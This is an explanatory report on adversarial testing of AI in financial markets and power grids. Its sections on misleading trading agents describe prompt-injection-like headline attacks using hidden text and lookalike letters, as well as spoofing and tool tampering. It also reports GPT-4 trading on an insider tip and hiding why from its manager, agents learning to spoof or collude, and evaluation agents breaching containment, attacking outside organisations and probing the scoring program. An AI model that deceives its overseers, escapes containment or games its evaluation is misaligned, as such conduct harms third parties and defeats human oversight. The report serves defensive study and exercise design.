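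After the flash crash, exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares, but these did little to help Knight. They did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and they responded to prices, whereas Knight's main problem was the size of its positions. It ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares and had sold another 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not own. Knight had set a 2 million dollar limit on the account that held these positions, but no software enforced it. An enforced limit would have blocked the orders early. A team testing an AI trading agent should therefore also check what happens when one of the firm's limits is missing.

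### How a simulated market works

Researchers test trading agents in simulated markets, which usually have these parts:

- an order-matching engine, which keeps the order book and matches orders as an exchange would, by best price first and then by time of arrival;
- background traders that follow fixed rules, such as trading at random, buying below an estimated value, following recent price moves, or quoting as a market maker;
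- the AI agents under test, which receive market data and send orders;
- an adversary that can, for example, place a large sale, withdraw a market maker or publish a false headline.

ABIDES, an open-source simulator that David Byrd, Maria Hybinette and Tucker Balch described in 2019, can run tens of thousands of traders and gives each message its own travel time. A team can run the same market with and without the AI agents, using the same random seeds, and compare how far prices fall. The comparison needs many seeds because a single extra order can change everything after it.

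Many firms use a backtest instead, which replays recorded prices to see what an agent would have earned. This is cheaper, but recorded traders can't react to the agent's orders. In real markets, the price change caused by a large order is roughly

$$\Delta p \approx \sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the order and $V$ the day's volume. If a share usually moves 2 per cent a day, an agent selling 1 per cent of the volume lowers the price by about 0.2 per cent. Twenty-five copies selling together lower it by about 1 per cent. In a backtest all 25 would sell at the recorded price, so the test would miss the damage they do to one another and to everyone else.

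Good simulators reproduce several statistical properties of real prices. Large moves are more common than on a bell curve, turbulent periods cluster together, and past returns are little help in predicting the direction of the next one. Reproducing these properties is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic. Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko showed in 2005 that a model in which traders place orders at random explained 96 per cent of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices across a group of London shares. If random traders can match a property of the market, matching it does not show that a simulator's traders would behave realistically in a panic.

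Most simulators also leave out borrowing and links between markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes sovereign bond markets in which heavily indebted hedge funds follow similar strategies in several countries. It cites market intelligence that such funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields by reducing their debts. A simulator with one asset and no margin calls could not produce that kind of selling, so an AI agent might look harmless in it and still set off a wave of forced sales in a real market.

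### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding means that many traders take the same side, either because they follow one another or because they respond alike to the same signal. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, has the most direct test of whether traders follow one another. It repeats a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had 32 finance professionals trade an asset of uncertain value. Each participant saw the trading history and a private signal, a colour that hinted whether the value was high or low.

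Following others is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the asset will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and each private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Two traders have bought, which suggests that both had good signals. The chance of a high value is then

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.845$$

and the asset is worth about 84.5. A third trader with a bad signal lowers this estimate to 70. If the price has already risen to 84.5, the third trader should sell, in line with the signal. But if the market maker doubts that the buyers knew anything and has raised the price only to 60, the third trader should buy and ignore the signal. Economists call this optimal herding. It makes sense for each trader, but it also means that private warnings stop reaching the price.

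Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models and averaged the results. Across versions of the experiment, the models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models disregarded their signals because of other traders' actions in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals. When the models did so, they traded against the crowd instead of joining it.

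The models relied too much on their own signals and missed some profits. Hansen and Lee therefore added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, as a firm might when adapting a model for trading. With this guidance, the models set their own signals aside when doing so was more profitable. Hansen and Lee say in the abstract that agents can be induced to herd optimally this way, though they add in the introduction that the agents remained reluctant to herd. Real firms will ask for profit, so the test without guidance probably understates how often a deployed agent would follow others.

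A variation that used colours as signals looks more like a red-team result. The models behaved much as before when green meant a probable high value and red a probable low one, but very few of their responses were rational when the researchers swapped the colours, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. A trading firm could cause the same problem by accident, since rising prices are conventionally shown in red in China and green in the United States.

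The study supports the view that AI traders could make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee suggest that fewer investors would chase rising prices, so bubbles might become less common. They cite experiments by Henning and colleagues (2025), in which language models given full information about an asset's expected income tended to price it near its fundamental value.

But the design excludes the second kind of herding. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many firms use the same model. Like data centres with identical protection settings, agents that share a model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 agents take their signal from one model reading the news, and that signal is right 70 per cent of the time. When an asset is good, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 sell it. Each agent would still score perfectly on the experiment's measure of rationality, because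 each followed its own signal.

A laboratory game in which traders take turns also cannot test the effects of speed. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, whose work Hansen and Lee discuss, argue that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it reacts to shocks so quickly.

The experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. Their developers have since released much more capable models. If these follow guidance about profit more faithfully, they might herd more, so researchers should repeat the experiment with them before applying the reassuring figures to them.

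### When investors rush to withdraw

Investors can also damage a market by all leaving a fund at once. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces the investors in a standard model of this problem with AI agents. Each agent decides whether to redeem (take its money out early) or stay until the fund's investment matures.

In a simple version, 100 investors each have one unit of money in the fund. Because it has to sell quickly, the fund gives up 1.2 units of assets for each unit it pays out early. If everyone stays, each investor receives 1.1 at the end. If half redeem, the fund sells 60 of its 100 units, and the remaining 40 grow to 44, which gives the other 50 investors 0.88 each. An investor therefore does better by staying if fewer than about 31 others redeem, and by redeeming if more do, so the expectation that most will stay, or that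 most will redeem, is self-fulfilling.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action earns and updates the estimate after every result. The other was a language model, which reasoned about the decision without any practice. Both kinds redeemed when the fund's investments were clearly weak and stayed when they were clearly strong. In between, where the theory allows either outcome, the Q-learning agents settled on a sharp threshold and acted together. The language models had identical instructions but made different predictions about what others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed.

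When the researchers added a risk that the investment would default, the Q-learning agents redeemed too often, even when staying was better. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience stops an agent from trying again. For example, if redeeming pays 1, and staying pays 1.2 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, staying pays 1.14 on average. But an agent that moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result would lower its estimate for staying from 1.2 to 0.96 after a single default. It would then prefer to redeem, and would get the results that could correct its estimate only when it experimented at random.

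A trading agent that encounters a rare loss in training can learn too much from it, whereas a grid controller may never encounter a blackout in training and so never learn to avoid one. A red team can test whether a trading agent overreacts to rare losses by placing a default at different points in training, then checking whether the finished agent sells when it should hold.

The default risk hardly affected the language models, because they reasoned in terms of average returns, but their behavior was hard to predict. When each model received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health, their beliefs about one another became more alike and they coordinated close to the threshold that theory predicts. Similar private estimates led the Q-learning agents to persistent partial redemptions. A supervisor who made funds publish more precise information might therefore reduce redemptions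 by Q-learning agents but make language models harder to predict.

These results come from a stylised game, so the size of the excess redemptions would not carry over to a real fund. The qualitative difference between the two types is more useful, because it means a team cannot test "AI investors" as one group and expect a single answer.

### Misleading a trading agent

Spoofing works on software that uses the order book to predict prices. A common input is the imbalance

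$$I = \frac{B-S}{B+S}$$

where $B$ is the number of shares on offer to buy and $S$ the number on offer to sell. With 1,000 on each side, the imbalance is zero. If an adversary adds an order to sell 500 more at a price slightly above the market, it drops to −0.2, and a program that expects prices to follow the imbalance may sell. The adversary can then buy cheaply and cancel the order.

Micah Goldblum, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues studied this weakness in learned models in 2020. They calculated small changes to recorded order books that made the models predict wrongly, while limiting how much the adversary could spend. An adversary could prepare one pattern of orders in advance and use it at many moments. Patterns designed for one model sometimes worked on another, so keeping the model secret would give only partial protection, as with the attacks on grid agents. The study used recorded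 data, so other traders could not respond to the fake orders, and its models were much simpler than current ones.

In 2017, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman used an interactive simulator to study a spoofer, a trader who places fake orders to mislead others. The spoofer profited from traders who learned from the order book but could not mislead those who ignored it. In later work with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, they proposed that exchanges hide the best few price levels in the book. This makes spoofing riskier because the spoofer cannot see how close a fake order is to being accepted. Honest traders also lose information, so the exchange has to judge how much to hide.

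Trading systems that use language models to read news can also be manipulated through headlines. Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov tested this in a study published in January 2026. Their adversary could alter headlines on only one day and had no access to the trading system. Some altered headlines used lookalike letters from other alphabets, which stopped a program from recognising the company's name. Others contained text, invisible to human readers, that reversed the headline's meaning for the model. Over a 14-month backtest, one day of altered headlines reduced the system's annual return by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

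A filter that standardises characters and removes hidden text should stop both tricks, but not a false story in plain words. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about 1 per cent within minutes before recovering. A backtest of one agent measures only that agent's losses, so it is little help in assessing an event like this, where what matters most is how many traders believe the same headline.

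Attackers can also target the tools an agent relies on. *TradeTrap*, a test framework from December 2025, interferes separately with the agent's market information, its strategy, its record of what it owns, and its execution of trades. Small changes to one part could lead the agent to put most of its money into a few shares, take on too much risk and suffer large losses. A false record of holdings is especially dangerous because the agent may keep buying shares it already owns, much as Knight's old software kept sending trades for orders that had already been filled. A separate record of positions and a limit the software can't change can help guard against both failures.

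### Agents that learn to manipulate or collude

A trading agent may also learn to manipulate the market without being told to. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd, one of the creators of ABIDES, trained a simple agent to maximise profit in a simulated market, and it learned to spoof. He then trained a second program to detect spoofing and used it to penalise the agent by lowering its reward. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This method works only for kinds of manipulation that the second program has been trained to detect.

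Testers can give a language model a fictional scenario instead of a reward. In 2023, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to improve its results, then gave it an illegal insider tip. In the main version of the test, GPT-4 traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may behave differently, partly because they are better at recognising such tests.

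Collusion is harder to detect because every order can look legitimate. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that reinforcement-learning traders in simulated markets could earn more than they would by competing, even without communicating. In some markets, each agent learned to trade less aggressively because the others retaliated when it didn't. In others, the agents shared a learning error that made them all too cautious, which Anand and colleagues compare to the excessive redemptions in their own study. A red team could look for either form of collusion by comparing the agents' joint profits with those of competing traders in the same market.

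Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, and that reliance on AI models could lead to herding, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

### Project Logos and the Bank of England

The Bank of England has gone further than most central banks in testing AI traders itself. In April it said it was simulating AI risks, including herding, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

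The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the main project in *Project Logos* (2026). It launched the project in June with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. The partners will build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project could fill the gap that Hansen and Lee left, because it starts from the concern that many firms will depend on the same models.

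Project Logos has not yet reported results. Because it focuses on portfolios, it may reveal a slow build-up of similar holdings more readily than a crash lasting a few minutes. Testing for such a crash would require a detailed order book and realistic delays.

The Bank of England's public warnings have become stronger as AI agents have improved. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first described current use and the second described what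 might happen. Hall had raised similar concerns in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, which suggested that a trading program might learn to amplify a shock because doing so was profitable.

The November *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. The committee also noted that agents could cause harm while each pursued its intended objective, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But it considered their use in systemically important functions limited. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 per cent of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, or about two firms, given the 105 full responses reported in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey was not confined to trading.

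In her June speech, Breeden said the simulations could explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals. A team could test the second idea by penalising an agent for its effect on prices during a fall, as Byrd did for spoofing. However, a firm that accepted the penalty voluntarily might lose business to one that did not.

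Her last suggestion was for guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described these as measures under consideration, but she raised them in the speech as a question for research.

Circuit breakers have a mixed record. In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered after a five-second pause in trading. In March 2020, US markets stopped for 15 minutes on four days and reopened in an orderly way each time. But China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. It had ended trading early on two of its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after the market opened. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt locked them in, although prices might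 have fallen sharply anyway.

A switch that stopped only AI traders would also remove buyers if AI agents place many of the buy orders, much as the withdrawal of market makers did in 2010. Exchanges would also need to know which orders come from AI, and orders from a conventional algorithm advised by an AI agent might not count. If one firm's software is at fault, as in Knight's failure, cutting off that firm would be enough.

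Testers can compare these options in a simulated market by replaying the same crash with no halt, a halt for everyone, and a halt for AI agents only. They should tell the agents the rule, because otherwise the simulation would leave out the rush to sell before the market hits the threshold, which may have defeated the Chinese breaker.

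## How is an exercise designed and run without causing the harm it studies?

To test safely whether an AI system could black out a region, a red team keeps the system's dangerous decisions from reaching the equipment they would affect. Someone outside the team has the authority to stop the exercise.

This section illustrates each step with an invented example. A power company has a regional control room that serves a million customers, and it is considering a controller that proposes switching actions. An operator accepts or rejects each proposal, usually within a few minutes. The company wants to test the controller before putting it into service.

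### Outcome, boundary and adversary

The team first defines the unacceptable outcome precisely enough that two people watching the same run would agree on whether it happened. "The AI makes a bad decision" is too vague. In the example, the team chooses "more than 50,000 customers lose supply for over an hour after an operator accepts a proposal". It also writes down that the exercise itself must never send a command to a real switch.

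Next the team decides which parts of the system to include in the test. It includes the controller, its data feed and the operators, as well as the relays, because they control what happens in the first second after a mistake. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous proposal in one stressful scenario out of 200. If operators reject nine out of ten of these proposals, one scenario in 2,000 leads to a dangerous action. If operators working through a storm reject only half, the figure is one in 400. A test of the software alone would miss this difference. The team leaves out neighbouring grids and represents them by fixed flows, so it cannot claim anything about blackouts that start in those grids.

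The team then states what the adversary knows and may do. It decides to run three versions:

- a storm, which removes lines with realistic probabilities and has no aim;
- an outsider, who can falsify five readings but has never seen the controller;
- an insider, who can do the same but has a copy of the controller to practise on.

In all three cases, at most two power lines fail in any hour, and nobody may alter the controller's software. The team reports the results for each case separately because they call for different remedies. Secrecy is not a reliable remedy even if only the insider succeeds, as Pan and colleagues' black-box attacks showed.

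### Where to run the test

No single environment is realistic, cheap and safe, so most programmes need several.

| Environment | Realism | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Good for power flows, poor for people and for anything the programmers left out | Low per run | Very little if the computer has no outside connection |
| Digital twin, a simulation that real data keep matched to one particular grid | Better for local detail such as switch positions and settings | Moderate, with constant upkeep | A stolen copy would help an attacker |
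| Real devices wired to a simulator | Relays and control computers respond as they would in service | High, and slow | Damage to the devices on the bench |
| Physical test grid | Real electricity and real switching, on a small network | Very high | Injury and damaged equipment |
| Shadow operation, in which the controller receives live data but cannot act | Real conditions, without the effects of the controller's actions | Moderate, over months | A wrong connection could let commands through |
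| Tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario | Good for authority and communication, poor for software behaviour | Mostly staff time | Someone may take it for a real emergency |

Speed largely decides the order in which to use them. If a half-hour scenario takes one second in software, a single processor can run 86,400 a day. Real relays work in real time, so a bench can run only 48 a day. In the example, the team runs 200,000 scenarios in software, replays the 40 worst failures in a digital twin, and tests the six that look most credible with real relays and real operators.

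Shadow operation provides weak evidence about rare failures, even though it seems the most natural test of an advisory system. After 90 days without a dangerous proposal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the share of days with one. The grid also follows the operators' choices, so the controller never faces the consequences of its own. Shadow operation is better for finding differences between the simulator and reality, such as a sensor that reports every ten seconds instead of the two seconds used in the simulator.

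A tabletop exercise can find faults that no simulator models. For example, a company's operators might spend an afternoon on a scenario in which the AI controller keeps proposing an action they have rejected and the telephone line to the neighbouring control room is dead. They might discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch the controller off.

#### National facilities and exercises

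Most utilities can't build all of this themselves. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory set up Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) to look for risks in AI-based grid management. Utilities, suppliers, regulators and academics met for two days at its first workshop. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR*, many suppliers there admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they were eager to sell. The Department of Energy then funded a project called AMARANTH to work on the safety and resilience concerns the industry had raised.

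The laboratory has a test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage that real regional networks use. A team there can check whether a protective relay with AI features responds properly to real current. But a test grid is far too small to reproduce a cascade across a country, so the team has to simulate the rest of the network.

TAIGR follows the model of an earlier federal programme, CyTRICS, which tests industrial control equipment for security weaknesses. Participation is voluntary, and experts from industry, government and the laboratories vet the methods. This may persuade suppliers to submit products they would otherwise withhold, but a supplier with a weak product can stay away. Idaho National Laboratory describes the programme's aims and facilities but gives no test results, so TAIGR is evidence that the industry recognises the problem but does not yet show how grid AI performs.

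GridEx, the exercise that NERC's information-sharing centre has run every two years since 2011, involved about 250 organisations and more than 15,000 people in 2023. Participants receive messages describing cyber and physical attacks on the grid and respond as they would in a real emergency, without touching live equipment. Executives and officials hold a separate tabletop discussion about decisions that no single utility can make.

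GridEx is good at exposing confusion between organisations. It is not designed to test an AI controller, because the organisers script the grid's condition in advance, so the exercise cannot show how the grid would respond to an unexpected switching action. A utility could connect a simulator to its own part of the exercise and let its controller make proposals. It would then learn things it could not learn by testing on its own, such as whether operators still check proposals properly when three other organisations are calling them.

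### Who can stop the exercise

An independent control group knows the whole plan, approves changes to it, and can end the exercise at any time. In the example it has four members: an operations manager who is not on shift, a protection engineer, a security officer, and someone from outside the company. It includes no one from the red team or the developers, because the red team would be tempted to continue until it found one more failure and the developers have a launch date to meet.

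The control group also keeps the exercise separate from real events. If a real storm arrives during the operators' afternoon session, someone has to know which alarms are part of the exercise. The operators know they are in an exercise but not which scenario they will get, because knowing the scenario would make them more suspicious of the controller than they would be at work.

The group agrees the stopping rules before anything starts. It will end the exercise if:

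- any message leaves the test network;
- the real grid needs the staff or the equipment;
- someone mistakes an exercise message for a real one;
- the team discovers a fault that already exists in live equipment.

A simulated blackout is not a reason to stop the exercise, since its purpose is to produce one. To stop the exercise, a member of the group disconnects the test network by hand. This works even if software does not respond to an instruction, which matters when the adversary is an AI agent. Only the group can authorise a restart.

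### Record, fix and test again

The team records everything needed to replay a run: the simulator's starting state and random seeds, the version of the controller, every reading it received and every proposal it made, and what the operators saw and did. An LLM agent's answers vary, and its developer may withdraw the model, so the team also stores the full text of each response to replay through the simulator.

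One of the six failures in the example shows why the timings matter. At 17:02 a line overloads, and the controller proposes splitting a substation to relieve it, which is sound at the time. At 17:04 another line fails. At 17:06 the operator accepts the proposal, but the split now disconnects the only remaining supply to a town with 80,000 customers. A log that recorded only the proposal would show a correct decision followed by an unexplained blackout.

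Neither the controller nor the operator made an obvious error, and retraining the controller would not help much. The company instead decides to make each proposal expire after two minutes and to have software recheck it against the current state of the grid when the operator accepts it.

The team then replays the original failure, along with versions with slightly different times and loads, and all of them now end safely. This is necessary but fairly weak evidence, because the developers knew which failure they had to prevent. So the team also tests failures it had withheld from the developers and runs the whole search again. In the new search, the team finds that the recheck relies on the same switch readings as the controller, so an adversary who falsifies one reading can defeat both. The company adds a measurement from a separate source, and the team starts another round.

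It also has to repeat tests that the controller passed before, because a fix can cause new problems. A two-minute expiry, for example, could make proposals lapse repeatedly during a storm while the operators are on the telephone.

### Testing banks while they are open

Financial regulators have gone further than power companies by asking firms to let testers attack their live systems. The Bank of England introduced the first large scheme of this kind, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU. Both use threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate groups known to target the firm.

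Both divide the work in much the same way. A threat-intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, and writes the scenarios. A separate team of testers carries them out over several weeks or months without telling the firm's defenders. A small control group inside the firm knows about the test and manages its risks, while staff from the regulator follow its progress. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm agrees a plan of repairs with its regulator.

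The testers aim to prove that they could have caused harm and stop before causing it. For example, they might show that they had reached the screen where employees release payments, without releasing any. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a password or a foothold inside the network so they don't waste weeks or resort to riskier methods at the outer defences.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, made such tests mandatory for some firms in the EU. Authorities choose the firms, mainly large or systemically important ones, and each must test at least every three years. The test must cover live systems that support critical or important functions. Under detailed rules in effect since July 2025, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. A firm may use its own staff as testers under certain conditions, but it must hire outside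 testers for at least every third test, and the largest banks must hire them every time. The European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 so that firms can follow it to meet DORA's requirements.

These schemes cover AI models only in part. If a learned model helps a bank run a critical function, the test can include the model's computers and data feeds. Testers might show that they could alter the news or prices that a trading agent receives. But the rules do not require anyone to find out what the agent would do next, and a live test is a poor way to do so because it allows one attempt, while a simulation allows thousands. Testers also can't legally try spoofing on a real exchange to see whether it deceives the agent. A scheme that starts from the methods of known attackers is also likely to favour familiar attacks over rare ones.

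A firm could combine the two approaches by using the live test to find which inputs an intruder can reach, then falsifying those inputs in a copy of the trading system connected to a simulated market. The simulated attack would then be based on evidence of what an intruder can do rather than on a guess.

### The Bank of England's 2027 stress test

The Bank of England also runs exercises that don't attack any systems. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank invites all systemic firms in rotation, and participation is voluntary. In the 2024 test, firms modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption on their own business, supplied data and attended workshops to discuss their responses. The 2026 test uses the failure of a cloud provider as its scenario, and its findings are due in summer 2027.

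The Bank of England's next stress test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable current models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed this in its November *Financial Stability Report*. The test will examine how firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, and has scheduled a December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

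In July, the Bank of England said it was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and that these would probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. One of its concerns is disruption that occurs without a successful attack. AI models now find software flaws so quickly that firms have to install far more patches, and a rushed patch can itself cause an outage. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 423 flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

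Small risks add up across many corrections. Suppose a bank installs 50 corrections a month and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of interrupting an important service. The chance of at least one interruption is about 5 per cent a month. With 500 corrections a month, it is 39 per cent. If many banks install the same faulty correction on the same night, they could all lose the service at once.

Like most current official exercises, the 2027 test treats AI mainly as a source of trouble for the firm. It does not test the firm's own AI agents. The Bank separately runs system-wide exploratory scenarios, which trace how a shock passes between banks, funds and markets, and the next one may come closer to that subject. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that turmoil caused by AI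 is one option for that scenario. One source said the Bank had not decided.

### AI as the tester

Red-teaming a control system manually takes scarce experts a long time, so laboratories have begun giving parts of the work to AI. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) connected Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to software tools and had it imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

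The time saved matters most for repeated tests. A team that needs weeks to reproduce an attack may do it once, repair the weakness and assume that the repair works. If reproducing the attack takes three hours, the team can repeat it after every change. However, the estimate comes from the researchers themselves and concerns one project, in which the plant had no AI controller. The task was to imitate attacks, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could discover a rare failure that nobody had imagined.

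During one run, a tool the researchers supplied failed, and the model switched to another known technique that did the same job. Anthropic presents this as resourcefulness, which is desirable in a tester. For the control group, it is also a warning that a list of approved tools does not limit what the agent will do.

In another PNNL project, a program uses reinforcement learning to develop multi-step attacks that combine computer intrusions with physical effects. Experts can guide it with their own knowledge. It trains offline against an emulator, so its failed attempts do no damage. PNNL has described the method and its purpose but has not yet reported how well it works. The approach resembles the adversaries that researchers have trained against grid agents, but adds the computer network that a real attacker would have to get through.

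The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models can get through simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, describes two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best attempt at that time completed three of the seven industrial steps. By July, the Bank of England reported that recent models had completed both of AISI's harder ranges, which appear to be the same two. The networks were small and had no active defenders.

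AISI has since built harder ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved one called Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range had stronger security and no planted route in, though AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a business network and contains no power equipment. The result therefore suggests that AI testers can find their own way through an organisation's office computers, but it doesn't show how well they would handle a substation.

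### When the adversary leaves the test

A tester that capable needs strong containment, and in 2026 two leading developers found that theirs was too weak. OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

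At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

Both companies then suspended some of their work. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and tightened its internal controls. But on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

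The number of agents probably mattered in the Hugging Face case. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap in the barrier. The chance that at least one finds it is then about 70 per cent, and if the agents can communicate, that one can tell the others. A containment failure is therefore a rare event of the kind that red teams study, and a successful trial with ten agents is weak evidence that the barrier will hold against a thousand.

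Detection was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In a power grid exercise, it would be far too late to learn from the victim that the test had escaped.

If the company in the example uses an LLM agent as its adversary, it can apply these lessons before the exercise starts. The test network should have no physical route to the control room or the internet, and its passwords should work nowhere else. A person should try to break out of the network before the agent runs, to find configuration mistakes that the agent could exploit. The control group should watch outgoing traffic with equipment that the agent cannot reach, and the scoring program should run on a separate machine. If the exercise uses many agents, the group should decide which of them may communicate with each other, and it should record every channel they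 could use.

These precautions make the exercise somewhat less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up the manual for a relay, as a human attacker would. The team can copy the manuals the agent is likely to need onto the test network, but should accept that it will forget a few.

In September both companies also committed to having outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. These evaluators could do some of the work of an independent control group if they have the power to stop a run as well as report on it.

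### What the law requires

No major jurisdiction has a law that plainly requires adversarial testing of every AI system that helps run a power grid or trade in a market, but several laws partly cover such testing.

| Law | What it requires | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers must carry out and document adversarial testing of the model | 2 August 2025 |
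| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Suppliers must test the system and make it resilient to errors and attacks | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| DORA | Selected financial firms must undergo threat-led tests of live systems | 17 January 2025 |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Firms must test algorithms before use and stress-test their systems every year | 3 January 2018 |
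| NERC reliability standards | Operators of the most important control systems must actively check them for weaknesses every three years | July 2016 |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of testing, but it mentions "adversarial testing" only for the most powerful general-purpose models. That duty falls on the model's developer, who may know nothing about the control room where a customer has installed the model.

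The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and protect them from threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers would probably need some adversarial testing to show that they have done this, though the Act does not prescribe a method. For most of these systems, the provider assesses its own compliance.

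These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in service before the deadline is generally exempt until someone changes its design significantly, so the delay also increases the number of controllers that may never have to comply.

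It is uncertain whether the controller in the example counts as a safety component. It probably does if its purpose is to prevent dangerous overloads. If its purpose is to find cheaper ways to run the grid, a supplier might argue that it has no safety function, even though a wrong switching action would do the same damage either way. The Act's high-risk list doesn't include trading agents.

For them, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more useful. A firm has to test a new algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems, introduce it within set limits, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. One of the annual stress tests doubles the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. This would expose a system that fails under heavy traffic, but not an agent that can handle that traffic and sells everything after a misleading headline, or one that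 becomes dangerous only when fifty other firms use the same model.

The NERC standards concern computer security and predate the present interest in AI, but they include a precaution that is sensible for any exercise. Operators should run active checks in a test environment that matches the live system or, if they use the live system itself, in a way that minimises harm. They must also document how the two environments differ.

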